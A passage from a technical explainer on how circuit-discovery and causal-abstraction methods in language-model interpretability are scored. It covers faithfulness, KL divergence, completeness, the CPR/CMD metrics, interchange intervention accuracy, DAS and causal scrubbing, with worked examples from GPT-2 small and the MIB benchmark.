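The ratio can fall above or below this range. Suppose the logit difference is 3.56 in the full model and 0 in the empty circuit. A circuit with a logit difference of 5 then scores 1.40, which can happen when the circuit omits components that lower the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. A circuit with a logit difference of −1 scores −0.28, because it gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a score of −0.85 for a circuit that EAP found in GPT-2 on a version of IOI with three people. The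 circuit had 5% of the edges and was tested on the same kind of prompt it was found on.

The corrupted prompt determines which logit difference gets a faithfulness score of 0. With Hanna and colleagues' corrupted prompts, the empty circuit has almost no preference between the two names. Mueller and colleagues instead replace the second "John" with "Mary", so the wrong answer becomes the right one. By symmetry, the empty circuit should then have a logit difference near −3.56, and a circuit with no preference between the names would score 0.5 instead of 0. The score also depends on the type of ablation, so *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports several checks instead of a single faithfulness score.

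The ratio also becomes unstable when the model barely performs the task, because the denominator is close to 0. Hanna and colleagues excluded prompts on which GPT-2 small did poorly from one of their harder tasks.

Averaging can hide errors on individual prompts. If the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 6 on one and 0 on the other, the averages agree and $f$ is 1. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) avoids this by comparing the circuit with the model on each prompt before averaging. In the example, the mean absolute error would be 3.

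### Comparing the whole output distribution

The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so a circuit that made both names a hundred times less likely would leave it unchanged. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a probability of 49% on average, and most of the remainder goes to words other than the two names. A circuit could get the probabilities of those other words entirely wrong and still have a faithfulness of 1.

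KL divergence, which ACDC uses in its search, covers every word $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_M\|p_C)=\sum_t p_M(t)\,\log\frac{p_M(t)}{p_C(t)},$$

where $p_M$ and $p_C$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to the next word. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical, so a circuit gains nothing by outperforming the model. It also works for any task, even one with no obvious pair of right and wrong answers.

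But KL divergence has no upper bound, so a value of 0.3 may be good on one task and poor on another. It also penalises a circuit for shifting probability between words that have nothing to do with the task. The logit difference is better for studying how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", while KL divergence is better for testing whether the circuit can replace the model on these prompts.

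### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can lack parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that runs two identical, separate sub-circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and succeeds if either does. $C_1$ is faithful by itself, but a full explanation should include both. Their completeness criterion removes the same components from the circuit and the model and checks whether the two still agree. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

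$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the proposed circuit is $C_1$ and $K$ is all of $C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit and it fails, but the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The large score reveals the omission.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They removed random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets found by a search that added one component at a time to maximize the score. The random subsets and the classes gave small scores, but the search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own criterion. The subsets found by the search mixed heads from several classes and mostly had no clear interpretation.

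Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit that left out the negative heads (described below) and the backup heads, which take over when the main heads fail. The naive circuit was more faithful than the full one. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46. But when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model did much better. On the subsets from the search, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly.

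Minimality checks for unnecessary components. Removing one component at a time would not work in the example with two sub-circuits, because each covers for the other. Wang and colleagues therefore require that for every component $v$ there is some set $K$ of other components such that

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. To show that a component of $C_1$ matters, they would first remove $C_2$. Every component of the IOI circuit passed, but some only just, with a score of about 1% of the original logit difference, or 0.04.

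Arcuschin and a co-author show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that these formulas do not always match the ideas behind them. Some incomplete circuits become complete when components are removed, and a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that is also faithful, complete and minimal. Both problems occur in a simple model whose three components add 3, 1 and −1 to the logit difference, for a total of 3. The first two components form an incomplete circuit, because together they give 4. The first component alone gives 3, like the full model, and removing it from both the circuit and the model leaves each with 0. It therefore counts as a complete circuit, although it omits two components that affect the output. The whole model is also faithful, complete and minimal, even though it contains this smaller circuit. The completeness criterion only tests the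 removal of components in the circuit, so it cannot detect two outside components that cancel each other.

### Components that hinder the task

Real models contain cancelling components. In GPT-2 small, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11 attend to the indirect object, as name movers do, but lower its logit. Patching the direct path from either head to the logits raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues call these heads negative name mover heads and speculate that they help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when its answer is wrong.

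Whether a circuit should include negative heads depends on its purpose. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the part of the network that makes it perform the task well, and for them a negative head is a distraction. Others want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures, so they need the negative heads to explain why the logit difference is 3.56 and not higher.

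Discovery methods can implicitly favour one goal. ACDC, for example, tends to drop the negative heads when it maximises the logit difference. For methods that score edges, Hanna and colleagues note that taking the edges with the highest signed scores gives a circuit that performs better, but this discards edges with a large negative effect. They rank edges by absolute score because they want complete circuits.

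### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues turn the two goals into separate metrics for their benchmark. Both metrics evaluate a discovery method over a range of circuit sizes, so the result does not depend on where the experimenter sets the cut-off. If $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, then

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

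The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It rewards a method for finding components that help the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It penalises any departure from the model's behaviour. *Query Circuits* (2025) points out that CMD treats departures above and below 1 alike, so a faithfulness of 1.2 is penalised as much as 0.8. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find circuits that make the model perform well and CMD to explain the model's full algorithm, even when it produces undesirable behaviour.

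For any one series of circuits, the two metrics differ only because of overshoot, where faithfulness rises above 1. If $O$ is the area of the curve above 1, the definitions give

$$\text{CPR}+\text{CMD}=1+2O.$$

Without overshoot, CMD equals 1 − CPR, so both metrics rank methods in the same order. But a method can raise its CPR by overshooting, which means exaggerating the behaviour. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) found that overshoot accounts for most of the CPR lead that one method, MAttr, has on this benchmark.

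The identity does not apply to every pair of published scores, because the benchmark may compute them on different circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a competition entry, reports that the benchmark's code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. It adds that ranking by absolute score can make circuits less faithful by selecting too many negative edges.

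Mueller and colleagues approximate both integrals from ten circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. They connect neighbouring points with straight lines (the trapezoidal rule). The formula integrates over the share of edges, although their illustration of the curve has a logarithmic size axis. The published scores for random circuits, between 0.68 and 0.75 on the benchmark's tasks, fit the formula. A curve that stays at 0 up to half of the edges and reaches 1 only for the full model would have a CMD of 0.749 over edge share, but 0.95 over its logarithm.

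The choice of axis determines how much each size interval counts.

| Share of edges in the circuit | Share of the total area over edge share | Share on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 0.5% to 1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1% to 2% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% to 5% | 3% | 13% |
| 5% to 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% to 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% to 50% | 30% | 13% |
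| 50% to 100% | 50% | 10% |

Circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for 90% of the area, and those with less than 2% account for about 2%. The trapezoidal rule gives the circuit with half of all edges a weight of 0.40, more than the eight smaller circuits combined. In GPT-2 small, that circuit has about 16,000 edges, too many for anyone to interpret. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1% to 2% of the edges.

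Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 when they contain less than 1% of the edges and 1 otherwise, and another method's circuits have the same jump at 10%. The second method needs ten times as many edges, but their CMD scores would be 0.007 and 0.074, both far better than those of random circuits. A small difference in CMD can therefore correspond to a large difference in circuit size. A logarithmic axis would give small circuits more weight, and the *Area under curve* function in auto_circuit, a software library for circuit discovery, offers one as an option.

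Comparing methods that select nodes with methods that select edges also requires a common measure of circuit size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges. A head in the first layer of GPT-2 small has 409 outgoing edges, so including it uses 1.3% of the edge budget. If a method selects only some dimensions of a node's output, the node counts as proportionally fewer edges.

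### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Hanna and colleagues tested whether circuits that resemble a reference also behave like the model. They ran EAP, EAP-IG and actual activation patching on GPT-2 small for six tasks.

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected continuation | Change in the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to | Mary | a third name replaces the second "John" |
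| Gender-Bias | The nurse said that | she | "man" replaces "nurse" |
| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | a number above 41 | 1701 replaces 1741 |
| Capital–Country | Tirana, the capital of | Albania | another capital |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" replaces "keys" |
| Hypernymy | diamonds, and other | gems | an item from another category, such as cars |

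The first, second and fourth tasks use a logit difference, and the others use a probability difference. For each method, Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if none of these was faithful. They aimed for a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP in faithfulness on every task. The gap was about 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than and at least 0.2 on Capital–Country. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when their objective was the logit difference, while circuits from activation patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG avoided this plateau when its objective was KL divergence. Both EAP and EAP-IG circuits had high node overlap with reference circuits from causal interventions, so the difference in faithfulness was not visible from node overlap.

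On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. Unlike the other methods, EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which a circuit needs for high faithfulness on this task. Jaccard overlap counts this edge the same as any other, so a circuit that matched a 300-edge reference except for missing this edge would score above 0.99 and could still fail the task.

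Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits across tasks. They added two variants of Greater-Than, one about prices and one about number sequences, and the reverse of Capital–Country, for a total of nine tasks. For each task they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. They then measured its overlap with every other circuit and ran it on the other tasks. They divided its score on each of those tasks by the faithfulness of that task's own circuit.

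Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But most pairs of tasks had a cross-task faithfulness near 0, and a few closely related pairs had high values on both measures. These two groups can produce a high correlation even if overlap predicts little for the pairs that fall between them. The Hypernymy and Capital–Country circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit had only 0.2 on Hypernymy. The two Greater-Than variants had a similar overlap, 0.64, and high faithfulness in both directions.

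Jaccard overlap has one value for each pair of circuits, so it cannot predict two different results for the same pair. Here, much of the difference probably comes from size, since the Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others and does moderately well on several unrelated tasks. Hanna and colleagues conclude that moderate overlap predicts little about faithfulness. The cross-task test compares circuits for different tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about scoring a recovered circuit against a reference for the same task. The subject–verb agreement result is more direct evidence. Hanna and colleagues suggest that weighting edges by importance could bring a structural score closer to faithfulness. This would require researchers to publish edge scores with their circuits.

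### Statistical tests on published circuits

Faithfulness scores have no natural pass mark. Shi and colleagues replaced the pass mark with hypothesis tests and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues chose, the circuit has to win on 40% to 60% of prompts.
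- **Independence:** After the circuit is knocked out, the performance of the rest of the network on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's performance on it. Otherwise, some information relevant to the task remains outside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. Many repetitions show how much an irrelevant edge typically matters. Each edge of the real circuit should matter more than 90% of these.

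Two of the circuits come from Tracr programs. The induction circuit comes from a small transformer and continues repeated text. For example, it completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr xproportion | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr reverse | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
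| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests can identify a correct circuit. The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, but some of these failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one that was 10 above on half of the prompts and 10 below on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the data do not show a clear fault. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real fault.

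The minimality failures are partly due to how Conmy and colleagues converted the manual circuits into lists of edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI circuit had passed Wang and colleagues' own minimality check, which tested heads rather than edges.

Two more flexible tests compare a published circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges, despite being far smaller. The Docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. These circuits are clearly not arbitrary parts of the network, although they fall short of the ideal.

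The other flexible test measures the damage from knocking out a circuit. Removing any of the four non-compiled circuits did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But on IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the whole model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

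### Faithful but wrong circuits

Critics of the behavioural view object that a circuit can match the model's output without being what the model uses. Hanna and colleagues accept part of this objection, and their own results include a possible example. On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but circuits based on actual patching never performed as well. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out important heads that work against the right answer.

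They expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique, which would answer the objection if anyone could test completeness properly. This is difficult. In the IOI study, the circuit looked complete when tested on random subsets but not under a targeted search. Another approach is to run the network without the circuit and treat poor performance as evidence that the circuit contains everything relevant. Mueller and colleagues consider this unreliable because removing only part of the circuit can easily ruin performance. On subject–verb agreement, for example, corrupting the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block might be enough.

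Mueller and colleagues therefore added an InterpBench-style model with a known IOI circuit to their behaviour-based benchmark. They score methods on this model by edge AUROC, using the known circuit to check for missing components. The check covers only one small trained model, and a method that finds every edge in its circuit may still miss some in Llama.

Testing a proposed mechanism's predictions on new prompts gives further evidence about whether the model uses it. If GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again, such as "Mary had a good day" in a story where John then gives Mary some milk. The model then ranked the subject above the indirect object on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned the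 subject instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The result supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, but it does not show that the circuit's 26 heads do this.

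## Scoring a match to a known algorithm with interchange interventions

A circuit can have the right edges and give the right output without following the algorithm's steps. For example, one network might add two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, carrying the one if necessary, and then adding the tens digits, while another has memorised the answer to every pair. Both answer 42 to 17 + 25, and both might send information from the digits to the last token along the same edges, in which case neither edge overlap nor faithfulness would tell them apart.

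Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, therefore test the algorithm's intermediate variables directly. If the first network stores the carry somewhere, an experimenter can replace it with the carry from another sum. The algorithm predicts what the network should then answer, which may not be the answer to either sum. This test is based on the theory of causal abstraction, which treats an algorithm as a correct simplified description of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as changing the matching parts of the network.

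### Swapping the carry

The hypothesised algorithm takes the form of a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues use the method taught at school. If the two numbers have tens digits $x_{10}, y_{10}$ and ones digits $x_1, y_1$, then

$$C=\mathbf{1}[x_1+y_1\ge 10],\qquad T=x_{10}+y_{10}+C,\qquad U=(x_1+y_1)\bmod 10.$$

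$C$ is the carry, and the answer is $T$ followed by $U$.

An alignment assigns each variable $X$ a set of neurons or directions in the network, $\Pi_X$, and a function that translates their activations into values of $X$. For example, the carry might correspond to two directions in the residual stream at the second number. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, any claim that an algorithm faithfully describes a network is relative to a particular alignment.

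An interchange intervention tests the alignment on a pair of inputs, a base and a source. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, it works as follows:

1. Run the causal model on the source. The ones digits add up to 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Run the causal model on the base, where the carry would normally be 1, but set it to 0. The ones digit of the answer is still 2, and the tens digit falls from 4 to 3. The predicted output is 32.
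3. Run the network on the source and store its activation along the directions aligned with the carry.
4. Run the network on the base, insert the stored values along those directions, and recompute everything downstream. The swap succeeds if the network answers 32.

An intervention with no effect would leave the answer at 42, and one that copied everything from the source would give 77. An answer of 32 is therefore quite specific evidence that these directions encode the carry and little else.

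Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that succeed. For a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output on $b$ when $X$ is set to the value it takes on $s$, and $\mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on $b$ after the matching swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that when each base is its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

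With different sources, IIA can reveal a mismatch that ordinary accuracy misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but its IIA is only 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps give an output that the algorithm does not predict.

### Learning which directions to swap

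Early work aligned each variable with its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups. This fails if a variable is spread over neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with another AND network, which has two hidden neurons. Its inputs $p$ and $q$ are 0 or 1, and

$$h_1=0.94p-0.34q,\qquad h_2=0.34p+0.94q,\qquad O=h_1+h_2-1.8.$$

The network answers "true" if $O$ is above 0, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

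Suppose a researcher aligns $p$ with $h_1$ and $q$ with $h_2$. The base is $p=0, q=1$ and the source is $p=1, q=1$. Replacing the base's $p$ with the source's should make the answer true. But in the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94, so $O$ is −0.26 and the answer is false.

The swap fails because the weights rotate the input by 20°, so each neuron mixes $p$ and $q$. Rotating the hidden vector back by 20° makes its two coordinates exactly $p$ and $q$. Swapping the first coordinate then makes $O$ equal to 0.08, so the answer is true, and every other swap also succeeds.

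Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a suitable rotation by gradient descent while the network's own weights stay fixed:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable.
2. Start with $k$ random perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $Q$.
3. Take a base and a source with activations $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the chosen place. Replace the base's activation with
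$$h_b+QQ^{\top}(h_s-h_b),$$
which has the source's values along the $k$ directions and the base's values along all others.
4. Let the network finish its computation, and measure how far its output is from the causal model's prediction.
5. Adjust $Q$ to reduce this error, and repeat with many pairs.

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that takes four objects and determines whether the first two and the last two are either both equal or both unequal. The correct answer is "true" for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but "false" for A, B, C, C. A causal model with the two equalities as intermediate variables reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons found no alignment above 60%. A rival causal model that also solves the task, but whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, never exceeded 55%. These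 figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the pairs used for training, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

A perfect IIA can still be misleading about what a subspace represents. In their second experiment, Geiger and colleagues gave BERT pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and had it decide whether the first sentence implies the second. A causal model with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word of the pair entails the second reached 100% IIA in layer 9.

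Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the entailment subspace for the identity of the first word and found it with an IIA of up to 98%. They conclude that the subspace stores the two words rather than the relation between them. The original swap could not show this because moving both words also moves their relation. In the equality network, the same check gave an IIA of 50% or 51%, about chance, so that network seems to represent equality itself.

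### The score of an intervention that does nothing

IIA is hard to read without a baseline. In many pairs, the base and source have the same value for the variable, or the change makes no difference to the answer. An intervention that does nothing then counts as a success. If the output should stay the same in a share $c$ of the swaps, doing nothing scores $c$, and a more informative scale is

$$\frac{\text{IIA}-c}{1-c}.$$

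The rescaled interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 0 for doing nothing and 1 for a perfect match. If half of the swaps should leave the output unchanged, doing nothing gives an IIA of 50%, so an IIA of 75% becomes 0.5.

The correction can be large. In the AND task, only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer, so doing nothing scores 75%. The network with an IIA of 81.25% therefore scores only 0.25 on the corrected scale. Swapping the entire hidden vector would also score 75%, because the source's answer is often correct by chance when only two answers are possible.

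Researchers can also restrict the score to swaps that should change the output, as in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). An intervention that does nothing then scores 0, but the score leaves out swaps that change the output when they shouldn't. When $p$ and $q$ are aligned with single neurons in the rotated AND network, 30 of the 32 swaps succeed. One of the two failures occurs when both base inputs are 1 and the source has $p=0, q=1$. Swapping $q$ should change nothing, since $q$ is 1 in both, but the output flips from true to false. A score restricted to the eight swaps that should change the output would be 7 out of 8 and would exclude this error.

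The baseline also varies between tasks, so raw IIA values are not comparable across them. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues include the RAVEL task, in which a model completes facts about cities, such as "Paris is on the continent of". They balance the prompts so that about half of the swaps should change the answer. For the continent variable in Google's Gemma-2 2B, DAS has an IIA of 75% averaged over layers and 85% in the best layer. On the corrected scale, these are about 0.5 and 0.7.

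### What an intermediate score can mean

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%. The hypothesis might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading account of the network.

The network may follow the algorithm on only some inputs. For example, it might carry the one in unfamiliar sums but recall the answers to common ones. The causal model might also lack a variable. If the network stores a rough estimate of the total alongside the carry, changing only the carry creates a conflict, and the network may sometimes follow the estimate. Or the algorithm may be right but the alignment poor, as in the AND network before the rotation. Trying other layers and more dimensions can reveal a poor alignment, and failures that cluster on certain inputs suggest that the network mixes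 methods.

Pîslar and colleagues studied such a mixture in GPT-2 small, which they fine-tuned to add three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10. They compared seven causal models, each with one intermediate variable: a single number, the sum of two, or the sum of all three. DAS could locate each single number up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, every partial description was only partly accurate, which suggests that the network moves gradually from one stage of the sum to the next. Among the two-number sums, $X+Y$ scored highest, probably because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right and can already attend to $X$ when it processes $Y$.

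The causal model whose only variable was the total scored 100% in every layer. But this hypothesis is trivial, because it only requires that everything relevant to the answer pass through the layer, which would be true for any way of adding the numbers. A high IIA is little evidence of how a network computes its answer if the causal model doesn't include any intermediate steps.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore measure the strength of a hypothesis along with its IIA. They let different causal models describe different inputs, and define strength as the share of inputs that a non-trivial model describes. Their procedure has three steps:

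1. For each causal model, test every pair of inputs in both directions. The pair gets 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. For each model, collect inputs, starting with those that have the most successful swaps, for as long as the average over all pairs in the group stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its model, remove those inputs and repeat with the rest. Inputs that fit nowhere go to the trivial model.

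Another experiment applied the same method to a GPT-2 small fine-tuned to evaluate the task's 64 logical expressions. With a required IIA of 100% in layer 10, no single causal model covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination of two models covered 75% and another 88%. With a required IIA of only 80%, each model on its own covered all inputs, so all of them would have passed even though they describe different intermediate steps. An intervention that changes nothing probably scores well on this task too, since the only answers are true and false.

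Combined models are easier to fit than single ones. The procedure selects inputs using the same swap results that determine the final score, so some of the gain may be luck. It also returns lists of inputs without a rule for deciding which treatment each input gets. A combination would be more convincing if someone could state such a rule and test it on new inputs.

### Causal variables in the MIB benchmark

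MIB has a separate track for locating causal variables in language models. It compares DAS with methods that start from ready-made features and learn only which ones to swap. The features are individual dimensions of the hidden vector, its principal components (the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most), or the latents of published sparse autoencoders. Another baseline swaps the full vector. Mueller and colleagues test only examples where the language model answers both the base and source inputs correctly.

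The multiple-choice task uses questions such as what colour a brown box is, each with four options. The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the correct option, then looks up the letter at that position. Changing both the order and the letters in the source separates these two variables. Suppose the correct option is fourth in the base, with the letter D, and second in the source, with the letter R. Swapping in the source's position should make the model output B, the second letter in the base, while swapping in the source's answer letter should make it output R.

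The table shows the percentage IIA for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is for the carry in two-digit addition.

| What is swapped | Position of the answer | Answer letter | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) |
| Selected dimensions | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) |
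| Selected autoencoder latents | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) |

The answer letter is easy to locate, since even swapping the full vector works perfectly in at least one layer. Locating the position is better evidence for the algorithm. For the position, DAS reaches 91% in its best layer, compared with 68% for swapping the full vector, so DAS can largely separate the position from the letter.

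DAS has an advantage because it is the only method that uses the causal model to learn the directions themselves. One of Mueller and colleagues' main findings is that sparse autoencoder latents did no better than ordinary dimensions. However, an autoencoder never reconstructs the hidden vector perfectly, and the unreconstructed part keeps its value from the base input in these swaps, so they don't transfer any information about the variable that this part contains.

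The results for addition are much weaker. Half of the test pairs are random, and in about half of these the swap should leave the answer unchanged. In the non-random pairs, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, the answer should always change. Leaving every answer unchanged would therefore score about 25%. On the corrected scale, DAS in Llama scores 0.39 on average and 0.53 in the best layer.

Two versions of the MIB paper give different results for DAS on Gemma-2. In one, Mueller and colleagues report an IIA of 31%, with 35% in the best layer, and describe the result as at chance. They attribute Gemma's lower score relative to Llama to tokenization, since Llama has a single token for a multi-digit number and Gemma splits it into digits. In the other version, they report 56%, with 69% in the best layer, and see "only faint signs of success" in both models. These figures are slightly above Llama's,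 so there is no shortfall to explain. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reprints the lower figures.

In either version, it is unclear whether the models use a carry at all. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not, or may represent it in a way that no set of linear directions captures. The average over layers includes layers where the network may not have computed the carry yet, so the best layer's score is a fairer test of whether the network represents the carry anywhere.

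For the IOI task, Mueller and colleagues use mean squared error instead of IIA because a swap may change the logit difference without changing the answer. Their causal model predicts the logit difference from the subject's position and identity, and the score is the error of this prediction. In GPT-2 small, DAS has an error of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole head outputs.

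### Causal scrubbing

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) proposed a related test in *Causal Scrubbing*. An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing instead replaces activations with others that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and checks that the network still performs well.

Under the hypothesis in the addition example, a component matters only through the carry. Replacing its activation on 17 + 25 with its activation on 48 + 36, where the carry is also 1, should therefore leave the answer at 42. The experimenter also gives the parts of the network that supposedly play no role activations from random inputs. The experimenter makes all of these replacements together, working back from the output, so the test also covers the claims about what is irrelevant.

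The usual score is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L$ is the average prediction error and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the error when the output has no relation to the input. If the errors are 0.1 for the model, 4.1 for the random baseline and 1.1 after scrubbing, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the loss.

This score has a built-in baseline, which raw IIA lacks, and it reflects a drop in confidence even if the top answer stays the same. But like average faithfulness, it can hide errors on individual inputs. Vague hypotheses can also score well. If a hypothesis says that every detail of the input matters to every component, the experimenter can only replace each activation with itself, so the loss recovered is 100%. IIA has the same weakness with trivial causal models, but it provides more direct evidence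 for a particular variable because an intervention succeeds only if the network produces a specific new answer.

### Subspaces that work only when patched

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that successfully swapping a subspace can be an illusion. Suppose the activation along a direction $a$ records the variable, with −1 on the base and +1 on the source, but doesn't affect later components. Suppose also that the activation along a perpendicular direction $b$ strongly affects the output but stays at 0 on every normal input. Then neither direction explains how the network uses the variable.

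DAS might still choose the direction halfway between them, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The base and source differ by 2 along $a$, so swapping along this combined direction adds $a+b$ to the base's activation. This raises the value along $b$ from 0 to 1, which changes the output. The swap succeeds because it takes the variable's value from $a$ and changes the output through $b$, although the network never connects the two. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in the IOI task and in factual recall. They do not reject subspace swaps altogether, and they also present a successful case on IOI, where earlier circuit analysis indicated which components to examine.

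In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind DAS, argue that the proposed definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The rotated AND network is an example of the first point. Its output depends only on $h_1+h_2$, so raising one neuron and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect it. The correct direction for $p$, (0.94, 0.34), lies partly along the direction of that change. If a researcher removes that part and swaps only what remains, the IIA for $p$ falls from 100% to 75%, which is the score with no intervention. The correct direction therefore relies on a component that doesn't affect the output by itself, so it would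 look suspicious under a test for illusions.

Including a component that doesn't affect the output does not by itself discredit a subspace. A direction that affects the output after a swap but hardly varies on normal inputs, the other half of Makelov and colleagues' example, is a stronger warning sign.

### Alignments that do the computing themselves

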